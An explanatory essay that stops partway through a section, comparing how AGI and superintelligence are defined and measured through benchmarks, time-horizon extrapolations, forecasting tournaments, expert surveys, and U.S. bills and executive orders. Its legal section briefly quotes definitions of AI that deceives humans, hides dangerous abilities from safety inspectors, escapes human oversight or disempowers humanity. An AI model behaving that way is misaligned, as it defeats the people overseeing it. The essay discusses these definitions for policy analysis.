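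ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes, and that a common set-up makes comparisons between companies fair. That is a good reason to use 62.7 percent when ranking models. The higher score seems more relevant to whether people can keep up with AI, because OpenAI uses the same memory features in its products.

With a program written for particular games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from zero to 97.1 percent on one game but still scored zero on another. The program's developers had supplied much of the skill. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, contains no strategy for the games. It only provides a better memory, which lasts for one game.

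With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median among members of the public who finished the level, so Astra learns such games faster than a typical successful player. A definition like Bostrom's would require a comparison with the best players. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals.

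ARC-AGI-3 may soon stop distinguishing between the leading models. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent with a special set-up by December.

Keeping knowledge out of a test is also difficult. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier set of puzzles, the model used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code. Its training data had evidently included a lot of similar material. A developer can also generate millions of practice puzzles and train a model on the solutions, so that its score on a test of learning partly reflects practice.

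*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* argued in March 2026 that breadth of knowledge and reasoning about new problems are separate challenges, because models that scored over 90 percent in many subjects of a standard knowledge test scored below 20 percent on ARC-AGI-2. By December, according to Faisal, the winning entry in that year's ARC-AGI-2 competition had scored 91.25 percent. The two abilities still seem different, but a low score on one such test does not reliably predict how long the difference will last.

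### How long a task can be

People finish most ARC-AGI-3 games in a few minutes. For longer work, mostly programming, the research organization METR measures a model's time horizon. METR times skilled people on each task, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the horizon, or the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model completes 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work by how long it takes a person, and the model may finish much sooner.

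METR estimates how long a task must be, measured by the time it takes people, for a model to fail half the time. In May 2026 it estimated this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. A reliable estimate requires enough tasks of about that length, and METR's 2026 collection had only about 30 that take people eight hours or more.

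Suppose a model completes 24 of 30 eight-hour tasks. Its horizon is 32 hours if $\beta$ is 1 and 128 hours if $\beta$ is 0.5. If the model completes three more tasks, the 32-hour estimate rises to 72 hours. A few badly written tasks could therefore more than double the estimate.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to prepare. A 200-hour task occupies an expert for five weeks, and METR needs more than one expert to get a fair completion time. Even with longer tasks, the time horizon would compare the model with one skilled person at a time, so it is relevant to definitions based on individual capability but provides little evidence about how the model compares with groups.

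### Forecasting against a crowd

Forecasting comes closest to a fair contest between AI and the combined judgment of many people, because researchers have well-established ways to combine people's forecasts and can check all the forecasts against what happens. They often use the Brier score, $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

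Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 90, 60 and 30 percent, and it happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, with an average of 0.22. The median forecast, 60 percent, scores 0.16. That is better than the average score but worse than the best one, so an AI that beats the median forecast hasn't necessarily beaten every forecaster.

The Forecasting Research Institute launched ForecastBench in 2024. The benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and from regularly updated data on subjects such as the economy and armed conflict. They are all about future events, so no model can have read the answers. The first comparison with people used 200 questions, answered by about 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier tournaments.

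| Forecaster, 2024 | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median of the superforecasters | 0.096 |
| Median of the public | 0.121 |
| Best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.122 |

By October 2025 the best models had passed the public's median forecast. GPT-4.5, the leading model, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, adjusted for question difficulty (lower is better). The institute projected at the time that models would catch up with the superforecasters in late 2026, with a wide margin of error.

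In the Metaculus Cup, a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, AI systems compete directly with people. A system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth in the summer of 2025, and an AI system won the cup in 2026.

Winning doesn't quite mean beating the crowd. Metaculus compares each entrant with the others one at a time and averages the results:

$$\text{peer score} \propto \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\ln p - \ln p_i\right)$$

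Here $p$ is the probability that the entrant gave to what happened, and $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the other entrants' probabilities. Suppose the AI gave the outcome 40 percent and two humans gave it 90 and 10 percent. The AI's peer score is positive, because it gains more against the 10 percent forecast than it loses against the 90 percent one. But the average of the two human forecasts is 50 percent, which is better than the AI's 40.

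Entrants also earn more by answering more questions and keeping their forecasts up to date, which takes a person many evenings but an AI system very little effort. This gives AI systems a real advantage in practice, but it comes partly from doing more work rather than from better judgement. The human side of the comparison is also becoming harder to define, because people can consult AI models before forecasting.

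### Substitutes for a research field

Nobody can run a similar contest for DeepMind's definition of ASI. Employing 30,000 experts for ten years at $150,000 a year each would cost $45 billion and test the system on only one task. The experts would also have to forget everything they had learned since 2010, and the system would be ten years out of date by the time they finished.

Most tests have a ceiling near human level. *A Definition of AGI* caps its score at 100 points, and ARC-AGI-3 also caps its scores. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* rates each of ten abilities from 0 to 1 and suggests an expert team's performance as one upper limit. With that limit, a system slightly better than the team would get the same rating as one a thousand times better.

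Genewein and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to design a practical test of general superhuman intelligence. They suggest generating tests automatically, for example by having AI systems compete against each other. Such contests have no ceiling, but they only rank the systems, so someone would still have to work out where people belong in the ranking. They also suggest measuring progress on an open-ended goal such as science. They admit this would be slow and noisy, since a field may go years without a major advance for reasons unrelated to the quality of its researchers.

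Problems that have been open for decades make it easier to compare an AI with human experts, because the experts have already had time to work on them. GPT-6 Astra solved some of Erdős's conjectures that mathematicians had not solved in decades. But this doesn't show that Astra would outperform a whole field. Probably none of Erdős's conjectures has had anything close to 300,000 person-years of work, and some may have had very little serious attention.

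Testing AI on problems that people have failed to solve also favours the AI, because the human score starts at zero and a single solution puts the AI ahead. A list of problems that people had solved and AI had not would favour people in the same way. A fairer test would give both sides the same year to work on a fixed list of new problems, with the human side working without AI.

Another substitute would be to train a model only on text from before 2011 and see how much of the next decade's science it could produce. This test fits DeepMind's definition unusually well, because scientists in real fields have already produced the human results needed for comparison.

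The training text would be difficult to clean, because one web page with the wrong date, or an old book with a new preface, could reveal an answer. Earlier cut-offs also leave much less text to train on. Researchers in Zurich and Cologne have trained a small model, Ranke-4B, on 80 billion tokens of historical text, with one version limited to text from 1913 or earlier. Eighty billion tokens is about half a percent of the largest training sets of early 2024, so if such a model failed to discover relativity, the shortage of text might be the reason.

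Even the wording of a question can reveal too much of the answer. In 2012 biologists showed that they could program Cas9, a protein from a bacterial defence system, to cut DNA at a chosen place. Asking a model whose training data ends in 2010 whether bacterial defences could be used to edit genes would give it most of the idea. Asking for its ten best ideas in genetics would avoid that hint, but the examiners might then have to judge nine ideas that nobody has tried.

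Experiments are a further difficulty. If the model proposed an experiment that scientists carried out after 2010, the examiners could immediately give it the results, but they would have no results for a better experiment that nobody had run.

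## How the definition changes the forecast

Two people can agree about how fast AI is improving and still give dates for superintelligence that are years apart, because they define it differently. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, helps illustrate how large the gap can be.

### One trend, several dates

Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in May 2026, which was METR's lower bound for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and that it doubles every $T$ months. The number of years until it reaches $H$ hours is then

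$$\text{years} = \frac{T}{12}\,\log_2\frac{H}{16}$$

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. DeepMind's standard for ASI is tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, which comes to 400 million hours for a group of 20,000.

| Work to match | Hours | Doublings | Years, doubling every 4 months | Years, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person for a month | 167 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
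| One person for a year | 2,000 | 7.0 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 20,000 experts for ten years | 400 million | 24.6 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Everyone alive for a year | 16 trillion | 39.9 | 13.3 | 23.3 |

METR originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months, using models from 2019 to early 2025. Recent estimates are closer to four months, and METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2024 was 89 days.

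People who expect a doubling every four months would predict 2028 for a machine that can do a year of one person's work, and 2034 for one that can match a research field. With seven-month doublings, the dates are 2030 and 2040. The exact number of experts in the field hardly matters, because going from 20,000 to 40,000 adds only one doubling.

This is an illustration rather than a forecast, mainly because person-hours are not serial hours. METR times one person working alone, so a 2,000-hour task is one long piece of work whose later steps build on earlier ones. The experts' 400 million hours mostly run side by side, and no expert works for longer than ten years, or 20,000 hours. If only those 20,000 hours count, the horizon reaches them after about 10 doublings, or 3.4 years at four months each. If a group's output grows with the square root of its size, the experts' work is worth about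 2.8 million hours, which the horizon reaches in 5.8 years. The same definition and trend can thus give anything from 3.4 to 8.2 years, depending on how the experts' hours are combined.

The horizon also marks a 50 percent success rate, whereas DeepMind requires an ASI to beat the experts reliably.

The other problem is that the trend may bend. Suppose the first doubling takes four months, and each one after that takes 10 percent less or 10 percent more time than the one before:

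| Length of each doubling | Years to one person's year | Years to 20,000 experts' decade |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 10% | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Stays the same | 2.3 | 8.2 |
| Grows by 10% | 3.1 | 31 |

A small bend in the trend barely changes the date for meeting the easier standard but moves the date for the harder one by decades. If doublings keep getting shorter, the choice of definition hardly affects the date, because the horizon passes every threshold within a couple of years. The horizon would become infinite after 40 months, so this assumption has to fail eventually. Genewein and colleagues think AI that speeds up AI research could produce such growth for a while, but expect bottlenecks to slow it long before the horizon becomes infinite.

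Some evidence points the other way, toward slower growth. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks like METR's favour tidy tasks with clear answers, and that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of tasks AI completes 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. Naam seems right that horizons overstate what AI can do in an ordinary job. But four or five months at one company is a short period for judging growth, and the data must partly reflect which tasks employees chose to give to AI.

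### What the forecasters are waiting for

Elon Musk gave separate dates for AI surpassing any one person and surpassing everyone combined. In April 2024, he expected AI "smarter than any one human" around the end of 2025, and expected AI's total "sentient compute" to exceed that of all humans by 2029 (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*).

Musk partly justified these dates by the growth of AI hardware, which he put at tenfold a year or faster. At tenfold a year, hardware grows about 2,000 times between the end of 2025 and April 2029. For AI to equal eight billion people at the end of that period, it would have to equal about four million at the start. He gave no such figure. A system smarter than one person could exist as one copy or as ten million, so his date for beating one person doesn't determine his date for beating everyone.

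AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the 2025 forecast as missed. That seems fair under any definition that requires breadth, since GPT-5 scored only 57 out of 100 on the test that Hendrycks and colleagues based on the abilities of a well-educated adult.

In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus says Musk essentially just moved the date back by two years, but Musk also changed the standard. The new standard is easier because it leaves out physical work, but it also requires a system to be superhuman at every digital task, which is probably harder than being smarter overall than any one person.

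Musk's date for AI exceeding humanity's total intelligence has also moved. In July 2026 he told The Economist that this would happen in roughly five years, or about 2031, according to Népszava's *Elon Musk* (2026). Later that year he posted that superintelligence and robots "will vastly outperform humans in all fields of human activity". The post, as quoted in AzerNEWS's *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities*, gives no date.

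Eric Schmidt describes a much shorter gap between AGI and superintelligence. In an April 2025 talk, he described what he calls the San Francisco consensus, the expectations of many people in the AI industry there. They expected AGI in three to five years and computers smarter than the sum of humans within six, a gap of one to three years.

The gap between AGI and superintelligence in Schmidt's forecast is short partly because his AGI is already so capable. He described it as a system as smart as the smartest mathematician, physicist, artist and so on. That is close to Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence, although Bostrom required it to be "much smarter" than the best humans. Smith quotes a similar prediction from July 2025, that there would be specialized AI "savants in every field" within five years. Someone who shared Schmidt's expectations but used Bostrom's definition could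 announce superintelligence at about the time Schmidt announced AGI.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organization, divides the path to superintelligence into more steps. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has four milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job in AI research, but faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
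| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the thinking involved in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| ASI | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

The project estimated that human researchers working without AI would need roughly 95 years to get from a superintelligent AI researcher to ASI. In the scenario, this takes about a month because AI does the research hundreds of times faster. At 250 times normal speed, 95 years of research would take under five months, but the speed keeps rising, which shortens the time further.

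If this acceleration happens, the choice of definition matters little to the forecast, because all four milestones arrive within a year. It matters a great deal otherwise, since the last two could be generations apart. Even in 2025, the scenario's dates were earlier than some of its authors' median forecasts, and the project has revised its forecasts several times since.

The project later specified that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, an ASI's lead over the best humans must be twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. If the median professional scores 50 and the best human scores 90, an ASI needs 170. This is one of very few definitions that put a number on "greatly exceeds", although it only works on a scale where a difference of 40 points means the same at the top as in the middle.

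### Questions that somebody has to resolve

Forecasting sites need a more specific standard than Musk's, because someone eventually has to decide who was right. They therefore publish resolution criteria, the written conditions for counting a predicted event as having happened.

A Metaculus question asks how many months will pass between the first AGI and the first superintelligence, which it defines as a system that can do any task people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best people in each field. The fixed year serves the same purpose as 2010 in DeepMind's definition. Because the system only has to match the best people, not greatly exceed them, a forecast on this question could come true years before any system met Bostrom's definition.

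Metaculus's questions about AGI are more concrete. The question about "weakly general" AI requires a single system to pass a Turing test (holding a conversation that judges can't tell from a human's), correctly answer 90 percent of a set of questions about ambiguous pronouns, score in the top quarter on a school mathematics exam and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge with limited practice. A stricter question requires a system to pass a harder Turing test, assemble a model car and score highly in programming and general knowledge. In 2025, forecasters' median dates for the two questions were several years apart, even though both are about general AI.

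Precise criteria can also go out of date. The weaker question's Turing test comes from the Loebner Prize, a competition last held in 2019. A company whose system would probably pass has little reason to stage an old contest or train the system to play a video game from 1984. The question could therefore stay open long after most people think the event has happened.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey from April and May 2026 that asked panelists whether and when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a system better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100. Assuming that they do, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

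The phrase "assuming that they do" makes the forecast conditional on AGI arriving. If AGI has an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40 percent. The year by which AGI has an even chance of arriving is therefore later than the headline date.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI is smarter than any one human | End of 2025 |
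| Musk, April 2024 | AI's total "sentient compute" exceeds everyone's | 2029 |
| Musk, July 2026 | AI exceeds humanity's total intelligence | About 2031 |
| Musk, August 2026 | AI is superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 |
| Schmidt, April 2025 | AGI matches the smartest person in each field | 2028 to 2030 |
| Schmidt, April 2025 | ASI is smarter than the sum of humans | By 2031 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | ASI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 |
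| Metaculus | AI matches the best people at any task people could do in 2021 | A number of months after AGI |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI beats 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical occupations | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |

Definitions can't explain all the differences in this table. The institute's experts use a less demanding definition than *AI 2027* does, yet their date is more than twenty years later. The two forecasts evidently also differ on how fast AI will improve.

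Asking the same people about two standards avoids this problem. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers. About 22 percent said that AGI, defined as AI at the level of a well-trained person across many intellectual tasks, already exists. For ASI, which has to considerably exceed the best experts in a wide range of fields, the figure was 5.9 percent, or about six people. Their answer may be defensible, because AI already far exceeds the best people at chess, Go and predicting the shapes of proteins, and the definition doesn't specify how wide the range must be.

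### How one word moved a date by 69 years

Forecasts in older surveys also depended on the standard. Müller and Bostrom summarize a 2009 poll of 21 people at an AGI conference, who gave a 50 percent chance of AI passing a third-grade exam by 2030, passing a Turing test by 2040 and doing Nobel-level research by 2045. Harder standards got later dates, though 15 years may seem a short gap between a third-grade exam and Nobel-level research.

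In a 2012 and 2013 survey, Müller and Bostrom asked 170 people when machines would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave an even chance of this by 2040. The median estimate for superintelligence was a 10 percent chance within two years of such machines existing and a 75 percent chance within thirty. For the thirty-year period, people from the AGI conferences said 90 percent, while highly cited AI researchers said 50 percent.

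The method of combining answers mattered as much as the definition. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because respondents could choose any year up to 5000. A single answer of 5000 among 170 people raises the mean by about 17 years and barely affects the median.

These surveys don't isolate the effect of wording, because respondents could see all the questions or differed from one group to another. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that put different questions to random subsets of the same population. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. They asked 1,714 of them about tasks and 774 about occupations:

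- High-level machine intelligence arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- Full automation of labour arrives when it is possible to build machines that do any occupation better than people and at lower cost.

Both groups had to consider whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone would use them, and ignore jobs for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50 percent in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

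Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. It might be able to do every occupation sooner, since many tasks, such as solving crosswords, are not part of any occupation. The people asked about occupations nevertheless gave later dates than the people asked about tasks, so the two groups can't both be right.

The same gap has appeared in every survey in the series. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first, in which respondents gave a 50% chance of full automation within 122 years. The latest survey collected answers in December 2024 but was not published until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports its results.

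| Survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2024 figures come from 1,580 researchers, a response rate of about 10 percent. Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. The cause of the gap was still unclear.

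Grace and colleagues discuss several possible causes of the gap. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. This could explain some of the gap, but respondents would have to expect a very long disruption for it to explain all 69 years.

Before people answered about all occupations, they had given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over. These earlier questions seem a more promising explanation for the difference in forecasts. A standard that covers every occupation is met only when machines can do the hardest one, and these people had just been thinking about which one that might be. Someone asked about "every task" may instead think of ordinary office work.

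Respondents may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that they might expect people to keep AI out of at least one job. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask one group about the same four occupations before the tasks question, and ask another group the tasks question without them. If the first group's dates moved most of the way to 2116, thinking about examples would be the main cause of the difference.

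Forecasts also depended on whether respondents were asked for a year or a probability. Half gave the year in which AI would reach a stated probability, and the other half gave the probability for a stated year. For the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, an even chance was 17 years away in the first group's forecasts and 34 years away in the second's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-known weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the risk that optimists about AI are overrepresented in the sample.

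AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the answers about tasks and occupations together and gets a combined date of 2073. It notes that the date for tasks has received far more publicity than the date for occupations. Reporting both dates is better than reporting only the earlier one, but 2073 isn't a forecast for either definition. If one question confused people, averaging only halves the resulting error.

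The researchers' dates for more specific achievements also look too late. In 2023 they expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, but OpenAI's models seem to have done it in about three. When asked which occupations machines would take over last, the researchers most often named jobs in computing and mathematics. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same pattern over the past 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

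### Whether "smarter than all humans combined" can come true

No one can check a forecast of superintelligence under the sum reading without first choosing a unit. Musk's phrase "sentient compute" suggests computing power, which is measurable if one ignores the word "sentient". Suppose the world had chips equivalent to 20 million H100s in early 2026 and the total quadruples every year. The forecast date then depends on how much computation one attributes to a human brain. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a plausible range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second.

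| Operations per second, per brain | H100s needed to match everyone | When the world has them |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | 80 million | Early 2027 |
| $10^{15}$ | 8 billion | 2030 |
| $10^{16}$ (Kurzweil's figure) | 80 billion | Early 2032 |
| $10^{17}$ | 800 billion | 2033 |

Musk's dates of 2029 and 2031 are well within this range, so on this reading he could easily be right. But the total would pass the threshold regardless of what the chips were used for, and nothing else in particular would have to happen that day.

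Another way to resolve the question is to ask people whether it has happened, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its panel. This works for almost any wording, but the results are easy to misread. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, experts predicted, on average, that 23 percent of panelists would say that AI in 2030 most closely resembled a "rapid" progress scenario. The institute originally reported this as a 23 percent chance of the scenario and corrected it after critics objected. The two can differ greatly. If every expert were certain that exactly 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23 percent, but the chance of most panelists choosing it would be zero.

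The claim would be easier to test if it compared results instead of adding up intelligence. If it meant that AI does better than any group of people at every cognitive task, one task that people still did better would refute it. Someone defending a claim about total intelligence could always respond to such a task by saying that AI's total is higher.

Critics complain that vague standards protect forecasters, because a forecaster can claim success when an impressive model comes out or say that the real threshold is still ahead. Marcus accuses Musk of quietly replacing failed dates with new ones, and says that Musk ignored two offers of a million-dollar bet. To make the bet, they would have had to agree on what counted as a correct forecast.

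The usual defense of a vague definition is that it still conveys scale. A government that reads "smarter than all humans combined" can see that it should consider AI that could outmatch whole countries, but it would learn very little from "scores 75 percent on a list of exams." A forecaster may also be fairly sure that something enormous is coming without knowing which test will detect it. The Metaculus criteria show that a reasonable list of tests can quickly come to look arbitrary.

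The reply gives good reason to use the phrase, but not to attach a date to it. A government can decide whether to prepare for very powerful AI with a rough idea of its scale, but to decide whether to plan for 2029 or 2031, it needs to know what will be different in 2031. When a claim is bold enough, vagueness protects the forecaster less than critics suggest. For example, nearly everyone who grades Musk's 2025 forecast agrees that it failed.

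A forecaster could keep the phrase and add a few results that would count for or against it. Marcus did something similar at the end of 2024, when he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed on ten challenges for AI to meet by the end of 2027, such as writing Pulitzer-quality books. In September 2026, Marcus thought AI had met approximately none of them. One challenge was to turn arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check. Models now write their own new proofs in Lean, which seems close to meeting that challenge, though how close depends on how strictly one reads "arbitrary".

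## How laws, orders and proposed bans define superintelligence

Legislators who want to ban superintelligence need a definition that a court can apply, because anyone who breaks the ban may go to prison. American politicians and AI safety groups have written several definitions since 2024. These differ on whether AI must surpass individuals or humanity as a whole, and a presidential order uses the word for nearly all AI.

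### An executive order with no threshold

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes.

According to the full text in Hindustan Times, the executive order gives "super intelligence" the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* paraphrases that section as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. This definition doesn't require a system to know more than a person or do anything better than one. A spam filter qualifies because it predicts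 which messages are junk, and so does a program that recommends films.

Trump's January 2025 order on AI took its definition from the same section, as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* shows, so only the name has changed. The new order's stated purpose refers to "today's frontier systems" and their growing capabilities, which is a reason to rename a handful of leading models, but its definition also covers spam filters.

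The order also gave the president's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition for Congress to enact. He has to assess whether it should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI. Nobody seems to have reported a proposal by early December, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) doesn't mention one. Kratsios only has to send it to the president, so it may exist without being public.

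The definition would be difficult to draft because it must reflect the capabilities that the order describes, such as amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking new forms of creativity. These are hard to measure, and they don't separate superintelligence from weaker tools, since a good spreadsheet program also amplifies an accountant's ingenuity.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) six days before Trump signed his order. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of other advanced AI, reportedly models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, until a new federal department had written safety rules.

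Sanders and Casar's bill defines a superintelligence as a system that meets either of two tests, one for cognitive performance and the other for the threat to humanity. The wording of both tests varies across three sources. The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, dates from early September. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces their press release of 23 September, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) carries an Associated Press report from the same day.

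| Description of the bill | Cognitive test | Threat test |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, early September | Can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity |
| Press release, 23 September | "Exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" | Can destroy or disempower humanity |
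| Associated Press, 23 September | Exceeds human cognitive ability | Can plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

AI that matches a person across most cognitive tasks is AGI, so the early September wording would have banned AGI under the name of superintelligence.

The early wording might also have banned products already on sale, because today's leading models translate, program and solve mathematical problems at least as well as a typical person, and those are arguably a broad range of tasks. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he praised the technology's potential for medical breakthroughs. The later wording fits that intention better because it covers only AI that exceeds people, rather than matching them, in most domains.

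Both wordings leave open which people an AI has to exceed, and by how much. They could be read to include a system slightly better than a typical adult in 51 percent of domains, or only a system that beats the best expert in each.

A court would apply the statute's text, and short descriptions can leave out words that matter. Without "most domains", for example, the Associated Press version would cover a pocket calculator, which exceeds human cognitive ability at arithmetic.

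The threat test compares AI with humanity as a whole without adding up people's intelligence. To disempower humanity, a system has to overcome whatever people can do together to stop it. The press release also includes systems that could overthrow the federal government, which is a lower standard because one government is a much weaker opponent than all of humanity.

A threat test also depends on people's defences. Suppose a system could kill most of humanity with an engineered virus, and governments then installed equipment that removed viruses from the air in every building. The system might no longer count as a superintelligence, although it had not changed.

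An automated launch system connected to enough nuclear missiles could destroy much of humanity without being able to plan anything. It might be a superintelligence under the press release's wording, but not under the version the Associated Press reported, which includes the words "plan and execute."

According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Such bans would apply well before a system surpassed people at most things. A program that bluffs at poker has the capacity to deceive humans, so the statutory text would need to distinguish bluffing from, say, hiding a dangerous ability from a safety inspector.

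### Earlier bills, statements and draft treaties

Part of the early September wording closely resembles the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a year earlier. The bill would set up a testing programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, can match or exceed people across most domains, and may be able to change itself in ways that escape human control.

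Requiring all three makes the definition much narrower than one based on performance alone. A highly capable system that only answered questions, and never acted on its own, would not qualify. However, the label has few legal consequences in this bill. The department would have to prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence, but the testing requirement applies to developers of "advanced" systems. According to Congress Docket's summary, an advanced system is one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations.

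The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on building superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together. The first reading seems more natural, since saying that a runner is faster than all her classmates compares her with each classmate, not with their combined speed.

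The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has drafted a treaty that defines a superintelligence as an AI whose cognitive performance is so far above human level that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The Sanders and Casar bill uses a similar threat test but also includes disempowerment.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by the campaign group ControlAI, comes closest to defining superintelligence by aggregation. It describes AI companies as trying to build superintelligence that they believe will surpass the collective capabilities of all humans. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, has since defined superintelligence by the threat it could pose instead. In California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, he defines it as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security,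 escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

| Text | What makes a system a superintelligence | Individuals or humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14434 | Being AI at all | Neither |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, press release | Exceeding people in most domains, or being able to destroy or disempower humanity | Unclear for the cognitive test; humanity, or one government, for the threat test |
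| Hawley and Blumenthal | Autonomy, human-level performance in most domains, and possible escape from control | Probably individuals |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Significantly outperforming all humans at essentially every cognitive task | Probably individuals |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Being able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction | Humanity, as an opponent |
| *A Narrow Path* | Surpassing everyone's collective capabilities | Humanity, as a total |
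| Miotti's later definition | Compromising national security, escaping oversight and upsetting international stability | Countries, as opponents |

Nobody in this list defines superintelligence by how much a system knows. Even *A Narrow Path* refers to collective capabilities rather than collective knowledge.

### Three cases that separate the texts

Applying the same three examples to each text shows how much the wording matters.

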